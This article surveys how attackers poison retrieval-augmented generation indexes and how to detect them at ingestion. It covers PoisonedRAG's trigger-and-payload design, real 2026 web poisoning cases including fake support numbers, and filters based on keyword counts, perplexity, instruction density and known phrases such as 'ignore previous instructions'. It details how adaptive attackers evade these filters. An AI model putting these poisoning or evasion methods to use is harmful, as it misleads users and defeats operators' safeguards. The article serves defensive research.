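# Detecting poisoned documents as they enter a retrieval index: near-duplicate bursts, keyword stuffing and instruction density

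## How documents enter a retrieval index, and how an attacker uses that

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents fetched for each query as well as what it learned in training. The documents sit in an index, a searchable store that may hold a company's manuals, a copy of Wikipedia or a large part of the web. Operators like RAG because they can update the answers by updating the index, without retraining the model. But anyone who can get a document into the index can also influence the answers. Index poisoning (also called corpus poisoning) means adding or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and gives the answers, or takes the actions, that the attacker wants.

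Operators can screen for such documents at ingestion, the steps that add a new document to the index, or later, after a query has retrieved them. Screening at ingestion can use only the document and the circumstances of its arrival. How well it works depends on what the rest of the system will do with the text.

### From document to answer

Ingestion starts when a crawler downloads web pages, a connector copies files from a shared drive, or a user uploads a document. Software strips away the layout and splits long documents into pieces, often of a few hundred words, because a whole manual covers too many subjects to serve as evidence for one question. The index ranks each piece separately, so a poisoned paragraph can rank highly on its own, while a check that scores the whole document may miss it among the normal text. A neural network called an encoder then turns each piece into an embedding,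 a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The index stores the piece with its embedding and, in a well-kept system, a record of where it came from and when.

When a query arrives, the system ranks the stored pieces against it. The older method matches words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a document D this score for a query Q:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

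Here f(q,D) is the number of times the query word q occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the index. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and k₁ and b are constants, commonly about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes 1.0 times its weight. Two occurrences contribute 1.375 times the weight, ten contribute 1.96, and the limit is 2.2. Repeating query words therefore raises the document's score, but by less each time, and the added length reduces the gain.

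The newer method compares embeddings. The encoder turns the query into a list of numbers too, and the system looks for the stored lists closest to it, usually by cosine similarity. This measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical. The system can then match a question about cancelling a flight to a page on refunds for unused tickets, even if they share hardly any words. Some systems use the plain dot product instead, which also gives higher scores to lists with larger numbers. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that this makes retrieval easier to attack, since the attacker can also raise a document's score by making its numbers larger.

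Many systems blend the two rankings. Whatever the method, the system passes only the k highest-ranked pieces (the top-k) to the language model along with the question. If k is five, the piece ranked sixth has no effect on the answer.

### The two parts of a poisoned document

A poisoned document has to rank in the top-k for the attacker's chosen question and then change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They noted that the two can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. They therefore built each poisoned document from two parts, text that resembles the question and a payload that carries the false claim. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, a paper on filtering retrieved documents, use the term "trigger" for the part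 that gets the document retrieved.

Zou and colleagues tested the trigger and the payload separately and together. On Natural Questions, a standard collection of factual questions paired with Wikipedia text, documents that only repeated the question filled all of the top five places but produced the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Payloads without a trigger filled about half the places and succeeded for 69% of questions. Both parts together succeeded for 97%. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one page, the payload alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A false passage on the right subject can resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved without a trigger, which leaves no separate trigger for a defender to find.

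Payloads also differ in aim. Some plant a false fact, such as the claim in a short news-like passage from *PoisonedRAG* that Tim Cook has become the chief executive of OpenAI. Others plant an instruction telling the model what to answer, to refuse to answer, or, if it can use tools, what to do. Results conflict on which works better. Zou and colleagues found that their instruction variant succeeded less often than their false-fact attack on all three collections they tested, with rates of 62% and 97% on Natural Questions. In the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, instructions did better on Natural Questions, with 94% against 62% for false facts. The difference in aim matters a lot for detection because commands to a machine are rare in most ordinary documents, while a false statement of fact has the same form as a true one.

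### Why a handful of documents can be enough

*PoisonedRAG* is the usual starting point for estimating the size of the threat. It tested collections of 2.7 million texts (Natural Questions), 5.2 million (HotpotQA) and 8.8 million (MS-MARCO, drawn from web pages). The researchers took 100 questions with definite answers from each collection, then had GPT-4 choose a wrong answer to each question and write payloads of about 30 words. In the main test, the attacker could not read the index, query the answering model or examine the encoder, but could insert five texts per question. The system retrieved five texts for each question and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. It gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three collections, respectively. Without the attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

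An attack can work with only five texts in 2.7 million, roughly one in half a million, because retrieval ranks texts against each question. Nearly all of those millions of texts concern something else, so the attacker needs to outrank only the few that address the question. On Natural Questions, the inserted texts took 96% of the top five places, so the model received passages that nearly all agreed with one another.

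Adding good documents on the same question weakens the attack, as expected if that explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues added texts containing the correct answers to Natural Questions. In their set-up, the success rate of the black-box version of the five-text attack fell from 62% to 11% with a moderate number of additions and to 3% with a large number. Questions are more exposed when the index holds little about them.

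The 97% is also at the high end of what others have measured. Besides the 62% just mentioned, Bin Munir and colleagues got 67% on Natural Questions, with GPT-3.5-turbo answering from fifty retrieved documents instead of five. All of these answering models are old for late 2026, so the percentages are better evidence for the mechanism than for the failure rate of any current system.

Two later attacks use only one document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, in which the document presents the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's as current. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a short narrative in which invented events overturn the old answer and invented authorities endorse the new one. It succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the collection and the answering model,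 and matched the best rival single-document attack or beat it by up to 11 percentage points. However, these main tests used small samples, with at most 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They are good evidence that one document can override correct ones that the model reads alongside it, but weaker evidence that one document will reach the top-k in an index of millions. If it can, a defender who looks for clusters of similar documents may miss the attack, because there may be only one document per question.

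### Cases from 2026

Experiments on benchmark collections assume that the attacker can add documents. Three cases from 2026 involve systems that search the open web, where adding a document is often free.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a contest that never happened, and put himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The page had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search-trend data for the topic was a flat line. A Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with a rival page but failed. Germain guesses that by then his BBC article and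 several blog posts were repeating the original claim, even though the BBC article called it false. This fits the benchmark result above, except that here the documents already in place favoured the false claim.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied programs that run many web searches and write a cited report. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on eleven topics. Pages on platforms with user-generated content, mostly Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and the same pages repeatedly appeared for differently worded questions. To simulate an attack without changing live pages, the researchers intercepted the search results and appended about 13 words praising an invented product or business to the snippet of one recurring page. When the page appeared in the results, the agents'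 reports named the invented entity in 38% to 51% of cases. For the agent Co-STORM, the page appeared in 60.6% of runs, so 30.7% of all its runs produced a report naming the entity.

The attacker in that study needs no trigger, because the host page already ranks. A check therefore has to run again whenever the crawler fetches a changed version of a known page, and it has to look at what changed. In a further test, the researchers added the text to full Reddit threads, where it made up at most 4% of the words. The agents still named the entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved it.

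The third case is a fraud campaign known as Dark Sourcery, in which scammers plant false customer-service numbers where search engines and chatbots will pick them up. People who call the numbers reach a call centre that charges far more than the official fees. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, published on September 28, 2026, reports attacks on 374 brands, including major airlines and banks. Thousands of new posts appear each day, many on government and university websites, and the systems keep using archived copies after the originals are removed. The scammers write the phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters to get past filters. Google told the researchers that the matter fell outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible.

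The count of 374 comes from Vigilance Security, the firm behind the research, and is not an independent census, as IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* cautions. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* separately confirms the technique. It describes false support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, some of which search engines' AI features presented as genuine. It also describes PDF files that scammers had placed on hacked government and educational sites. A rule that automatically accepts documents from respectable domains would have admitted those files.

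### How to measure a check

Suppose 1,000 innocent documents and 10 poisoned ones arrive in a day. The attacker has written two poisoned documents for each of five target questions. A check flags 20 of the innocent documents and 8 of the poisoned ones.

Its false-positive rate, the share of innocent documents that it flags, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Its recall, the share of poisoned documents that it flags, is 8 in 10, or 80%, and the share that it misses, the false-negative rate, is 20%. Even with a false-positive rate this low, 20 of the 28 flagged documents are innocent, because innocent documents are so much more numerous. (In *PoisonedRAG*, "recall" has another meaning: the share of the attacker's texts that the system retrieves.)

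The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer. If the operator keeps all 28 flagged documents out of retrieval, the two missed documents can still be retrieved. If both concern the same question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer, the rate is one in five, or 20%. If they concern different questions and each works alone, the rate is 40%, although recall is the same. Good recall therefore does not guarantee a low attack success rate, especially against attacks that need only one document.

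Suppose the attacker learns how the check works and rewrites the ten documents so that it flags only two. Recall drops to 20%, while the false-positive rate stays at 2%. An attacker who adjusts to a defence in this way is called adaptive. Bin Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge: no awareness of the defence, knowledge of its general design, knowledge of the model inside it as well, and knowledge of everything down to the thresholds. They tested their own filter against the first two. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate was 3% when the attacker was unaware of the filter and 32% when the attacker knew its design and reworded the trigger. Adding a check by a language model reduced the 32% to 15%.

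### What a check at ingestion can and cannot see

That additional check runs at query time and takes 16 to 19 seconds per query. A check at ingestion runs only once per document, however often people ask about it later, so an operator can use slower methods. It also runs before anyone has seen a wrong answer, which leaves time to quarantine a document (hold it out of retrieval without deleting it) while a person reviews it. Ingestion software can also compare a document with everything else that arrived from the same source that week, while a filter at query time can usually examine only the few pieces that the query retrieved.

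Checks at ingestion run before the user has asked a question, so they cannot compare a document with the query. One of the filters in *TRIS* makes this comparison after retrieval, discarding documents whose opening words overlap too much with the question. It takes about 8 milliseconds and catches triggers that copy the question. At ingestion, the operator also cannot know which other documents will share the top-k with the new one, or therefore whether the model will read a false claim alone or beside a correct one.

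The remaining signals come from a document's text and its arrival. Keyword stuffing, the repetition or addition of query words to raise a document's rank, suggests a trigger. Instruction density, the share of sentences that tell a reader or a machine to do something, suggests a payload that contains instructions. Sentinel queries are test questions the operator keeps to see what a new document would rank for, and they partly make up for the absence of a real user. Comparing documents can also reveal near-duplicates, which differ only in small ways, groups that make the same claim in different words, and bursts, which are unusual numbers of similar documents in a short time. Simply deleting exact duplicates misses *PoisonedRAG*'s documents because the model that writes the payloads words each one differently, and filters for improbable-looking text fail because machine-written payloads are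 often more fluent than genuine web pages. The hardest document to catch is probably a single one that states a false fact in ordinary prose, on a subject that no sentinel query covers.

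## Keyword stuffing and repeated words

Long before language models began reading search results, people wrote pages to suit search engines' ranking formulas, usually by keyword stuffing. Checking for it at ingestion is natural because software can count a new document's words quickly and without knowing who will search for it. But counting helps only if attackers still have a reason to repeat words, and they have less reason with current retrieval systems than they had with older search engines.

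### Content features of web spam

Some of the clearest measurements come from *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006). The researchers labelled by hand a random sample of 17,168 English pages from a crawl of 105 million by Microsoft's search engine. They judged 2,364 of the sampled pages, or 13.8%, to be spam, then examined how the share of spam changed with each of several properties of the text.

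Titles were one place to stuff, since some search engines gave extra weight to query words there. The median title had about five words. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2% of pages had such long titles. (The tactic is not dead: *SearchInject* (2026), on hidden instructions in web pages, varies how much of the query a page's title covers.)

Two other features used common words. The researchers calculated what share of each page's text consisted of the 200 most frequent words in the collection. The median was about 38%. Some stuffed pages fell well below that, because a list of search terms leaves out the articles and conjunctions of normal prose. The researchers pointed out that a spammer could defeat this measure by repeating "a" many times, so they also counted how many of the 500 most frequent words appeared on the page. Spam was much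 more common among the few pages that contained at least three quarters of those words.

Compressibility was the best single feature for detecting spam. The compression program gzip replaces a repeated passage with a reference to an earlier copy, so repetitive pages shrink more. The median ratio of original to compressed size was 2.1, and 70% of the sampled pages with a ratio of 4 or more were spam. Used alone, this feature found 660 of the 2,364 spam pages, a recall of 27.9%. The published counts imply that it also flagged 364 of the 14,804 innocent pages, a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

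Combining the features helped a lot. The researchers trained decision trees, sequences of yes-or-no tests learned from the labelled pages, with each new tree trained to focus on the errors of earlier ones. Together, the trees found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the innocent pages (199 pages).

Those figures would be worse for documents entering a typical index, where poison is much rarer than spam was on the web in 2004. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned and the rates stayed the same, the check would flag about 16 clean documents for each poisoned one. The rates would probably change too. Web spammers wanted visitors from as many searches as possible, so they filled pages with popular words unrelated to the rest of the text. Someone poisoning an index for one question needs only the words of that question, which belong in a document on the subject.

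Google still lists keyword stuffing in its spam policy. Its examples are blocks of text naming cities to help a page rank in searches for them, lists of phone numbers "without substantial added value", and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. Google enforces the policy with automated systems and some human review, and sites that break it may rank lower or disappear from the results. The policy now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in Google Search. Google added that wording on May 15, 2026, and called it a clarification, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

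The policy defines keyword stuffing by the publisher's purpose and whether the text is useful to a reader, and it sets no threshold for repetitions. A human reviewer can judge both criteria, but a word count cannot distinguish a courier's list of delivery areas from a spammer's list of cities.

### What repetition gains the attacker

BM25 gives less credit for each additional repetition of a word, which makes plain repetition a poor strategy. For a query of five equally weighted words, a document of average length that contains one of the words ten times and none of the others scores 1.96 times the weight of a single word, while one that contains each word once scores 5 times that weight. An attacker who understands the formula will therefore cover the query's words rather than repeat one.

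BM25 also scores short texts higher, because it gives a word more weight in a shorter document. In an index where the average document has 100 words, a 40-word document containing each query word once scores about 6.6. Forty words are enough to hold a copy of the question and a false answer, so such a document can rank very well without any word occurring unusually often.

Repetition is even less useful against embedding search, because saying "refund" ten times does not make a passage ten times closer to a question about refunds. Including a copy of the question, as each *PoisonedRAG* document does at its start, brings the passage much closer, and the copy uses most words only once.

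The attacker may not need even that. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested retrieval from a collection in which 60% of the documents were high quality and 20% were low quality. With no poison present, low-quality documents made up 73% of what the system retrieved, and high-quality ones made up 6%. The paper attributes this to the low-quality documents' simple, confident wording, which produced embeddings closer to the queries. If this holds more widely, an attacker could make a document rank higher by writing it in plain, assertive prose, which word counts would not detect.

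*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for modern web pages. It compares many ways of detecting generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of rewriting pages so that AI search engines are more likely to cite them, using a collection of 3,200 optimised and ordinary texts. The frequency of a text's most common keyword did not help tell the two apart. It classified 62.6% of the test texts correctly, exactly the score for calling every text optimised.

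A classifier trained on the frequencies of many words and word pairs did much better, at 84.6%. But its false-positive rate differed by 56 percentage points between innocent texts written by AI and those written by people, so it had probably learned in part to recognise AI writing. That would be a serious fault at ingestion, because so many ordinary documents are now written with AI.

### TriShieldRAG's ingest guard

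In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a check of this kind as the first of three defensive stages and published the full formula. Their "ingest guard" calculates three scores for each document.

The first score measures repetition. It uses the document's lexical diversity, ω, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, and its top-token share, ε, which is the share of the text taken up by its most frequent word. The repetition score is

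$$p=\min\left[1,\;0.6\,(1-\omega)+2\,\max(0,\;\varepsilon-0.12)\right]$$

The first term grows as the vocabulary shrinks. The second stays at zero until one word exceeds 12% of the text, then rises quickly. The researchers call this their "perplexity detector", but it only counts words and doesn't use a language model.

The second score looks for three patterns:

- the document has fewer than 400 characters and contains a short sentence resembling a question, which adds 0.4
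- the document contains the exact wording of the attacked question, which adds 0.5
- the document uses a stock phrase of false authority, such as "verified records", which adds 0.3

The total cannot exceed 1. The third score measures how far the document's embedding lies from the average embedding of the collection. The released code never calculated that average, so the third score was zero throughout the tests. The guard therefore used the higher of the first two scores and blocked a document if that score was 0.5 or above.

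Suppose a 50-word text has 30 distinct words and uses one of them 10 times. Its lexical diversity is 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its top-token share is 0.2, which contributes 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. The repetition score is 0.40, so the text passes even though one word makes up a fifth of it. With the same number of distinct words, the attacker could use that word 12 times and still pass, but a thirteenth use would raise the score to 0.52.

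#### The test, and the flag that did the work

The main test used all 2.68 million passages of the Natural Questions collection and the original *PoisonedRAG* documents, five for each of 100 questions. The attack succeeded for 79% of the questions without a defence and for 1% with all three stages of TriShieldRAG. The ingest guard accounted for nearly all of this improvement, blocking the poison for 99 of the 100 questions. On HotpotQA, the three stages together reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 10%.

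Every poisoned document scored exactly 0.500, entirely from the flag for copying the question verbatim. The documents contained none of the stock phrases, and their repetition scores were too low to affect the total. The rule blocked them only because its threshold includes scores of exactly 0.5.

Mohanty and colleagues then tested an attacker who had read the specification. This attacker left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title, but did not change the false passage or run any optimisation. The scores of all 500 documents fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and the guard blocked none of them. The result was the same on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

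The attack was less effective without the copied question. Against an undefended system, its success rate fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 86% on HotpotQA. This fits the earlier finding that false passages on the right subject often reach the top-k on HotpotQA without a trigger. A check for copied questions can therefore force attackers to use a weaker attack on some collections, but not on all.

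The other two stages run after retrieval and did not make up for the loss. One ranks documents partly by how much vocabulary they share with the other retrieved documents, and the other has three language models vote on the answer. With the guard evaded, the full system gave the attacker's answer for 62% of the Natural Questions items, more than with no defence, and for 85% on HotpotQA. The poisoned documents for a question resemble one another, so once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, they looked more consistent than the genuine ones, and the system discarded genuine evidence. The vote gave no independent protection because all three models read the same documents. When all five documents were poisoned, the models agreed most strongly, and 99% of the answers were the attacker's.

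The experiment even favoured the defence by labelling the injected documents as coming from an untrusted source. An operator who could reliably apply that label would have little need for the other checks.

#### The question a defender does not have

The flag for a copied question compares each document with the question under attack. The researchers knew the 100 attacked questions in their experiment, but a defender at ingestion seldom knows which questions will be attacked. The researchers describe running the guard on documents after retrieval as equivalent to running it at ingestion, except for timing. That is true of the repetition score, but not of the copied-question flag, because it needs the question.

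An operator could compare new documents with a log of past queries, which might work well for a help desk that receives the same few hundred questions. This would still miss documents that target questions nobody has asked yet or that slightly reword logged ones. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that also depends on knowing the query. It checks retrieved documents for an unusual concentration of words related to the question and its answer, and it kept accuracy under attack between 76% and 88% with GPT-3.5 on three collections. The contrast it relies on is less clear in short passages.

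Mohanty and colleagues also do not report the guard's false-positive rate, the share of clean passages it would block. They did run the full system with no poison in the retrieved set, and it discarded a genuine document for 11 of 100 questions, but those errors came from the voting stage, not the guard. Measuring the guard's rate on the 2.68 million clean passages would have needed only word counts and a list of questions. Without that rate, the fall from 79% to 1% shows what the guard caught, but not how many clean documents an operator would lose by using it.

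### Perplexity filtering

Another check on a document's wording uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. The model reads the text from left to right and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. For a text of n words,

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gives every word (in practice, every word fragment) a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Fluent, predictable prose scores low, while a string of unrelated words scores high. A filter flags documents whose perplexity is above some threshold. It needs no query, so it can run at ingestion.

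A perplexity filter works against one kind of poisoned document. Some attacks search for strings of characters that move a document's embedding towards a question, and the results often look like garbage. *MIRAGE* (2025) measured log perplexity for several attacks. The median was close to 5 for an attack that produces such strings and about 1 for ordinary documents, so a simple threshold separated them. But the median was also about 1 for the paper's own attack, which writes fluent passages.

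Results against fluent poison are mostly poor. Researchers often report them as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, reported an AUC of 0.548 on Natural Questions and 0.760 on HotpotQA. The Natural Questions result was poor because poisoned documents had an average perplexity of 12.2 with little variation, while clean ones averaged 29.0 and varied far more. Genuine text includes tables, names, fragments and bad writing, while machine-written poison is tidier.

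On a collection of financial texts, the poisoned documents were more fluent than the clean ones, and a filter for high perplexity caught none of them. *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems, reports an AUC of 0.23, with over 60% of clean passages flagged and fewer than 20% of poisoned ones. Its AUC deserves some caution because the paper names a tokenizer as its scorer. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and does not assign probabilities, so it is unclear what the researchers calculated.

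*Beyond Explicit Refusals* notes that reversing the filter to flag documents that are too fluent, as an AUC far below 0.5 suggests, would have removed the most reliable legitimate passages from the financial texts. Attackers could also easily evade the reversed filter by writing slightly less fluently.

Perplexity filters can raise many false alarms even when nobody is attacking. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a plain perplexity filter on five collections without poison, and it flagged between 14% and 22% of the clean passages. When they added *PoisonedRAG* documents to Natural Questions, the filter missed 41% of them and flagged 70% of the clean passages, which is worse than flagging documents at random.

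Their alternative, RAGuard, splits each text in two, because a trigger and a payload joined together may not read like one piece of writing. It flags the text if either half's perplexity, or the difference between the two, is unusually high compared with 1,000 texts sampled from the collection. Another test flags texts that are unusually similar to the query. With all these tests, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and flagged 2.8% of the clean passages. On HotpotQA, it missed 5.9% and flagged 9.9%.

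An operator could run the split-text tests at ingestion, but not the comparison with the query. Cheng and colleagues report that performance fell noticeably when they removed any part of the method. They also concentrated on attackers who know the encoder and can optimise the trigger against it, which tends to make the trigger less natural. A document that is one fluent false passage has no break between its halves for the split-text tests to detect.

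Repetition also lowers perplexity, because a model can easily predict a phrase it has already seen. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that repetition alone moved poisoned documents into the perplexity range of fluent text. A check that looks only for high perplexity therefore misses the crudest stuffing. Ntoulas and colleagues found a similar pattern in web pages from 2004. They scored pages by how common their three-word sequences were, and spam was more frequent at both ends of the scale, with self-repeating pages at one end and random strings of words at the other. Using both checks closes this gap, but they still miss documents that are neither repetitive nor garbled, such as the text a language model produces when asked for a short factual passage.

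### Innocent documents that look stuffed

Many useful documents repeat words on purpose. A glossary repeats each term in its definition. Contracts repeat "the Supplier" because a synonym might refer to somebody else. When ingestion software turns a table into plain text, it may repeat the column headings in every row. Product lists are even more repetitive, since the entries differ only in size or colour. The scores below come from applying TriShieldRAG's repetition formula to invented examples.

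| Text | Words | Distinct words | Uses of top word | Score | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Stuffed text from the example above | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.40 | passes |
| List of 12 steel bolts in 4 widths and 3 lengths | 60 | 10 | 12 | 0.66 | blocked |
| Contract clause | 80 | 40 | 9 | 0.30 | passes |
| Long manual with a limited vocabulary | 5,000 | 800 | 300 | 0.50 | blocked |
| Two-word heading | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 | blocked |

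The bolt list is blocked, but the stuffed text is not. The manual is blocked because longer texts reuse more words, which lowers their lexical diversity even if the style stays the same. Scoring pieces of similar length would avoid this. The heading has the opposite problem of being too short. Neither word repeats, but each makes up half the text, far above the 12% allowance. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that short passages give unstable values for both measures. A minimum length would help, although poisoned passages can be short too.

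FAQ pages are a harder case because they set off the flag that worked. A good FAQ entry prints the question as people ask it and then answers it briefly. If that question is on the defender's list, the entry scores 0.5 for the verbatim copy and may score another 0.4 for being a short text that contains a question. The total can therefore reach 0.9, even though the entry may be the best document in the index on that question. Forum threads titled with the user's question would have the same problem. Scores based on rare words have a similar weakness on technical collections.

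Deliberate optimisation doesn't prove an attack either. Chu and colleagues ran their best detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for real users' queries. It flagged 8.9% of the pages as optimised for AI search, and 16.4% of the pages last modified in 2026. Some of these flags are surely errors, and some of the pages may be misleading, but many are ordinary marketing. An operator who quarantined every flagged page from the open web would lose about one search result in eleven.

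None of these studies reports false positives separately for glossaries, product lists, contracts or FAQs. Operators can measure these rates by running a check on documents they already trust and counting how many of each type it flags. A check could have a false-positive rate of 2% over the whole index and still block most of a parts catalogue.

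## Instruction density: text that gives orders

Word counts can help find a poisoned document's trigger, and instruction density can help find its payload if the payload contains an order, such as telling the model to recommend one product or to send the user to a particular website. In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants orders in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator.

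The simplest measure is instruction density, which counts imperative sentences, those that give an order:

$$\text{instruction density}=\frac{\text{imperative sentences}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

A text in which 3 of 12 sentences give orders scores 0.25. The calculation needs a reliable way to recognise an order.

### Finding orders by their grammar

A dependency parser is a program that works out how the words of a sentence depend on one another. One word, usually the main verb, depends on no other and is the root. In "The cook heats the oven", the root is "heats" and its subject is "the cook". In "Heat the oven", the root has no subject, which marks the sentence as an order.

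Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, turned this idea into seven rules. The work concerns systems in which a language model reads several citizens' opinions on a policy question and writes a statement of their consensus. A participant can submit an order to the model instead of an opinion, much as an attacker can put one in a document. The rules count these as orders:

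- a root verb without a subject ("Leave the UK")
- a verb joined to such a verb, as in "stop this and start that"
- a sentence beginning "let us" or "let's"
- a verb after "please"
- a sentence beginning "do not"
- a command with a stated subject but no "should" or "must" ("You stop that")
- less typical cases that the software recognises from the form of the verb ("Fix this")

The rules produce both false positives and false negatives. Grammar alone does not separate "You stop that" from a statement such as "You need a permit to park here", and one of the published examples of an order, "Help needed urgently", only reports a need. Conversely, "The answer should name this product first" has a subject and counts as a statement, although a language model may well act on it. An attacker who knows the rules can reduce the density to zero by rewording orders as statements about what ought to happen.

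Gudiño-Rosero used the parser as a yes-or-no detector that flags any text with more than one imperative, rather than calculating a density. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reports that the test used 753 genuine opinions and 10,926 texts containing injections. The parser did much worse than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a language model that labels texts according to a written policy. The model flagged 99.31% of the injections and none of the opinions. Its policy allowed imperative language that did not ask the AI to change the consensus, so a citizen could write "Leave the UK" without being flagged, even though the parser counts that sentence as an order.

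Both figures are probably optimistic. The injections came from 40 hand-written patterns with the topic changed, so they vary far less than the same number of independently written injections would. Zero false alarms in 753 opinions is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and at that rate an index of a million clean documents would produce 4,000 false alarms. The policy forbade participants to mention AI at all, which suits a debate about plastic bags but not an index that holds articles on AI.

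Orders are worth looking for because they often change a model's output. The 2025 paper compared styles of injection on three small models. Explicit orders, and texts insisting that no agreement was possible, changed the position of the consensus statement in 35% to 52% of cases, compared with 25% to 32% for emotional appeals and invented statistics.

### Why a recipe scores higher than an attack

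A recipe with 14 orders in 20 sentences scores 0.70, while an encyclopedia article with one planted order in 40 sentences scores 0.025. A threshold low enough to catch the article would flag nearly every recipe, manual and safety notice in the index. Gudiño-Rosero's rule also fails on this pair, because it flags any text with two or more orders and passes any text with one.

One remedy is to compare each document with the norm for its type. Suppose recipes in the index average 0.65 and encyclopedia articles 0.005, or one order in 200 sentences. The recipe is then close to its norm, while the article has five times the normal density. However, a single order is enough to produce that density in a 40-sentence article. If orders occur at random at the normal rate, about 18% of clean articles of that length contain at least one. The comparison therefore removes the suspicion from the recipe but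 gives only weak evidence against the article. An attacker can also choose a type in which orders are common, such as a how-to guide, so that a poisoned document with many orders looks normal.

Another remedy is to score short windows of text, so that the surrounding sentences cannot dilute a planted order. The order in the article raises the density to 0.20 in a five-sentence window and to 1.00 in a one-sentence window. But a clean article that ends by asking readers to send in corrections also has a one-sentence window with a density of 1.00.

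Asking whom the order addresses helps more. "Preheat the oven" is meant for a cook, while an order to disregard earlier instructions, or to mention a product in the summary, makes sense only to a system processing the text. Useful clues that an order addresses such a system include words such as "assistant" and "prompt", verbs such as "cite" and "summarise", and any claim to speak for the system's operator.

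Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a score from clues of this kind. The clues are attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, imitate the operator's instructions, give the model a new role, or evade detection. Adding the score to other detectors brought modest but consistent gains in some settings and helped at low false-positive rates in the harder ones. The score also gives a reviewer a reason for each flag, unlike a single number from a neural network.

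Some harmless documents also give orders to AI systems. Many software projects now include files that tell AI coding agents how to build and test the code, and some companies keep collections of useful prompts. The people who added these texts to the index may want them there. An operator can exempt known files, as long as outsiders cannot edit them.

### Lists of known phrases

Searching for wording that attackers commonly use, such as "ignore previous instructions", is the least computationally intensive way to find orders meant for machines. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did this for 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases from research papers, blogs and industry reports, then expanded the list to 3,963 by substituting synonyms. Their matching algorithm looks for all the phrases in a single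 pass, so a long list takes little more computation than a short one.

The pages came from about half of the October 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Two reviewers sorted all 31,206 matches by hand, using software that grouped similar cases. They confirmed 15,387 as instructions to an AI system and judged the other 51% harmless.

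In Common Crawl alone, the reviewers confirmed 12,075 of 27,860 matches, so 57% were innocent. This rate is the better guide for an index of web pages, because the other two sources supplied only results that already matched a phrase, and nearly all of those were genuine. The innocent matches included tutorials, documentation, example source code and news articles about prompt injection, since an article that warns about an attack often quotes it word for word.

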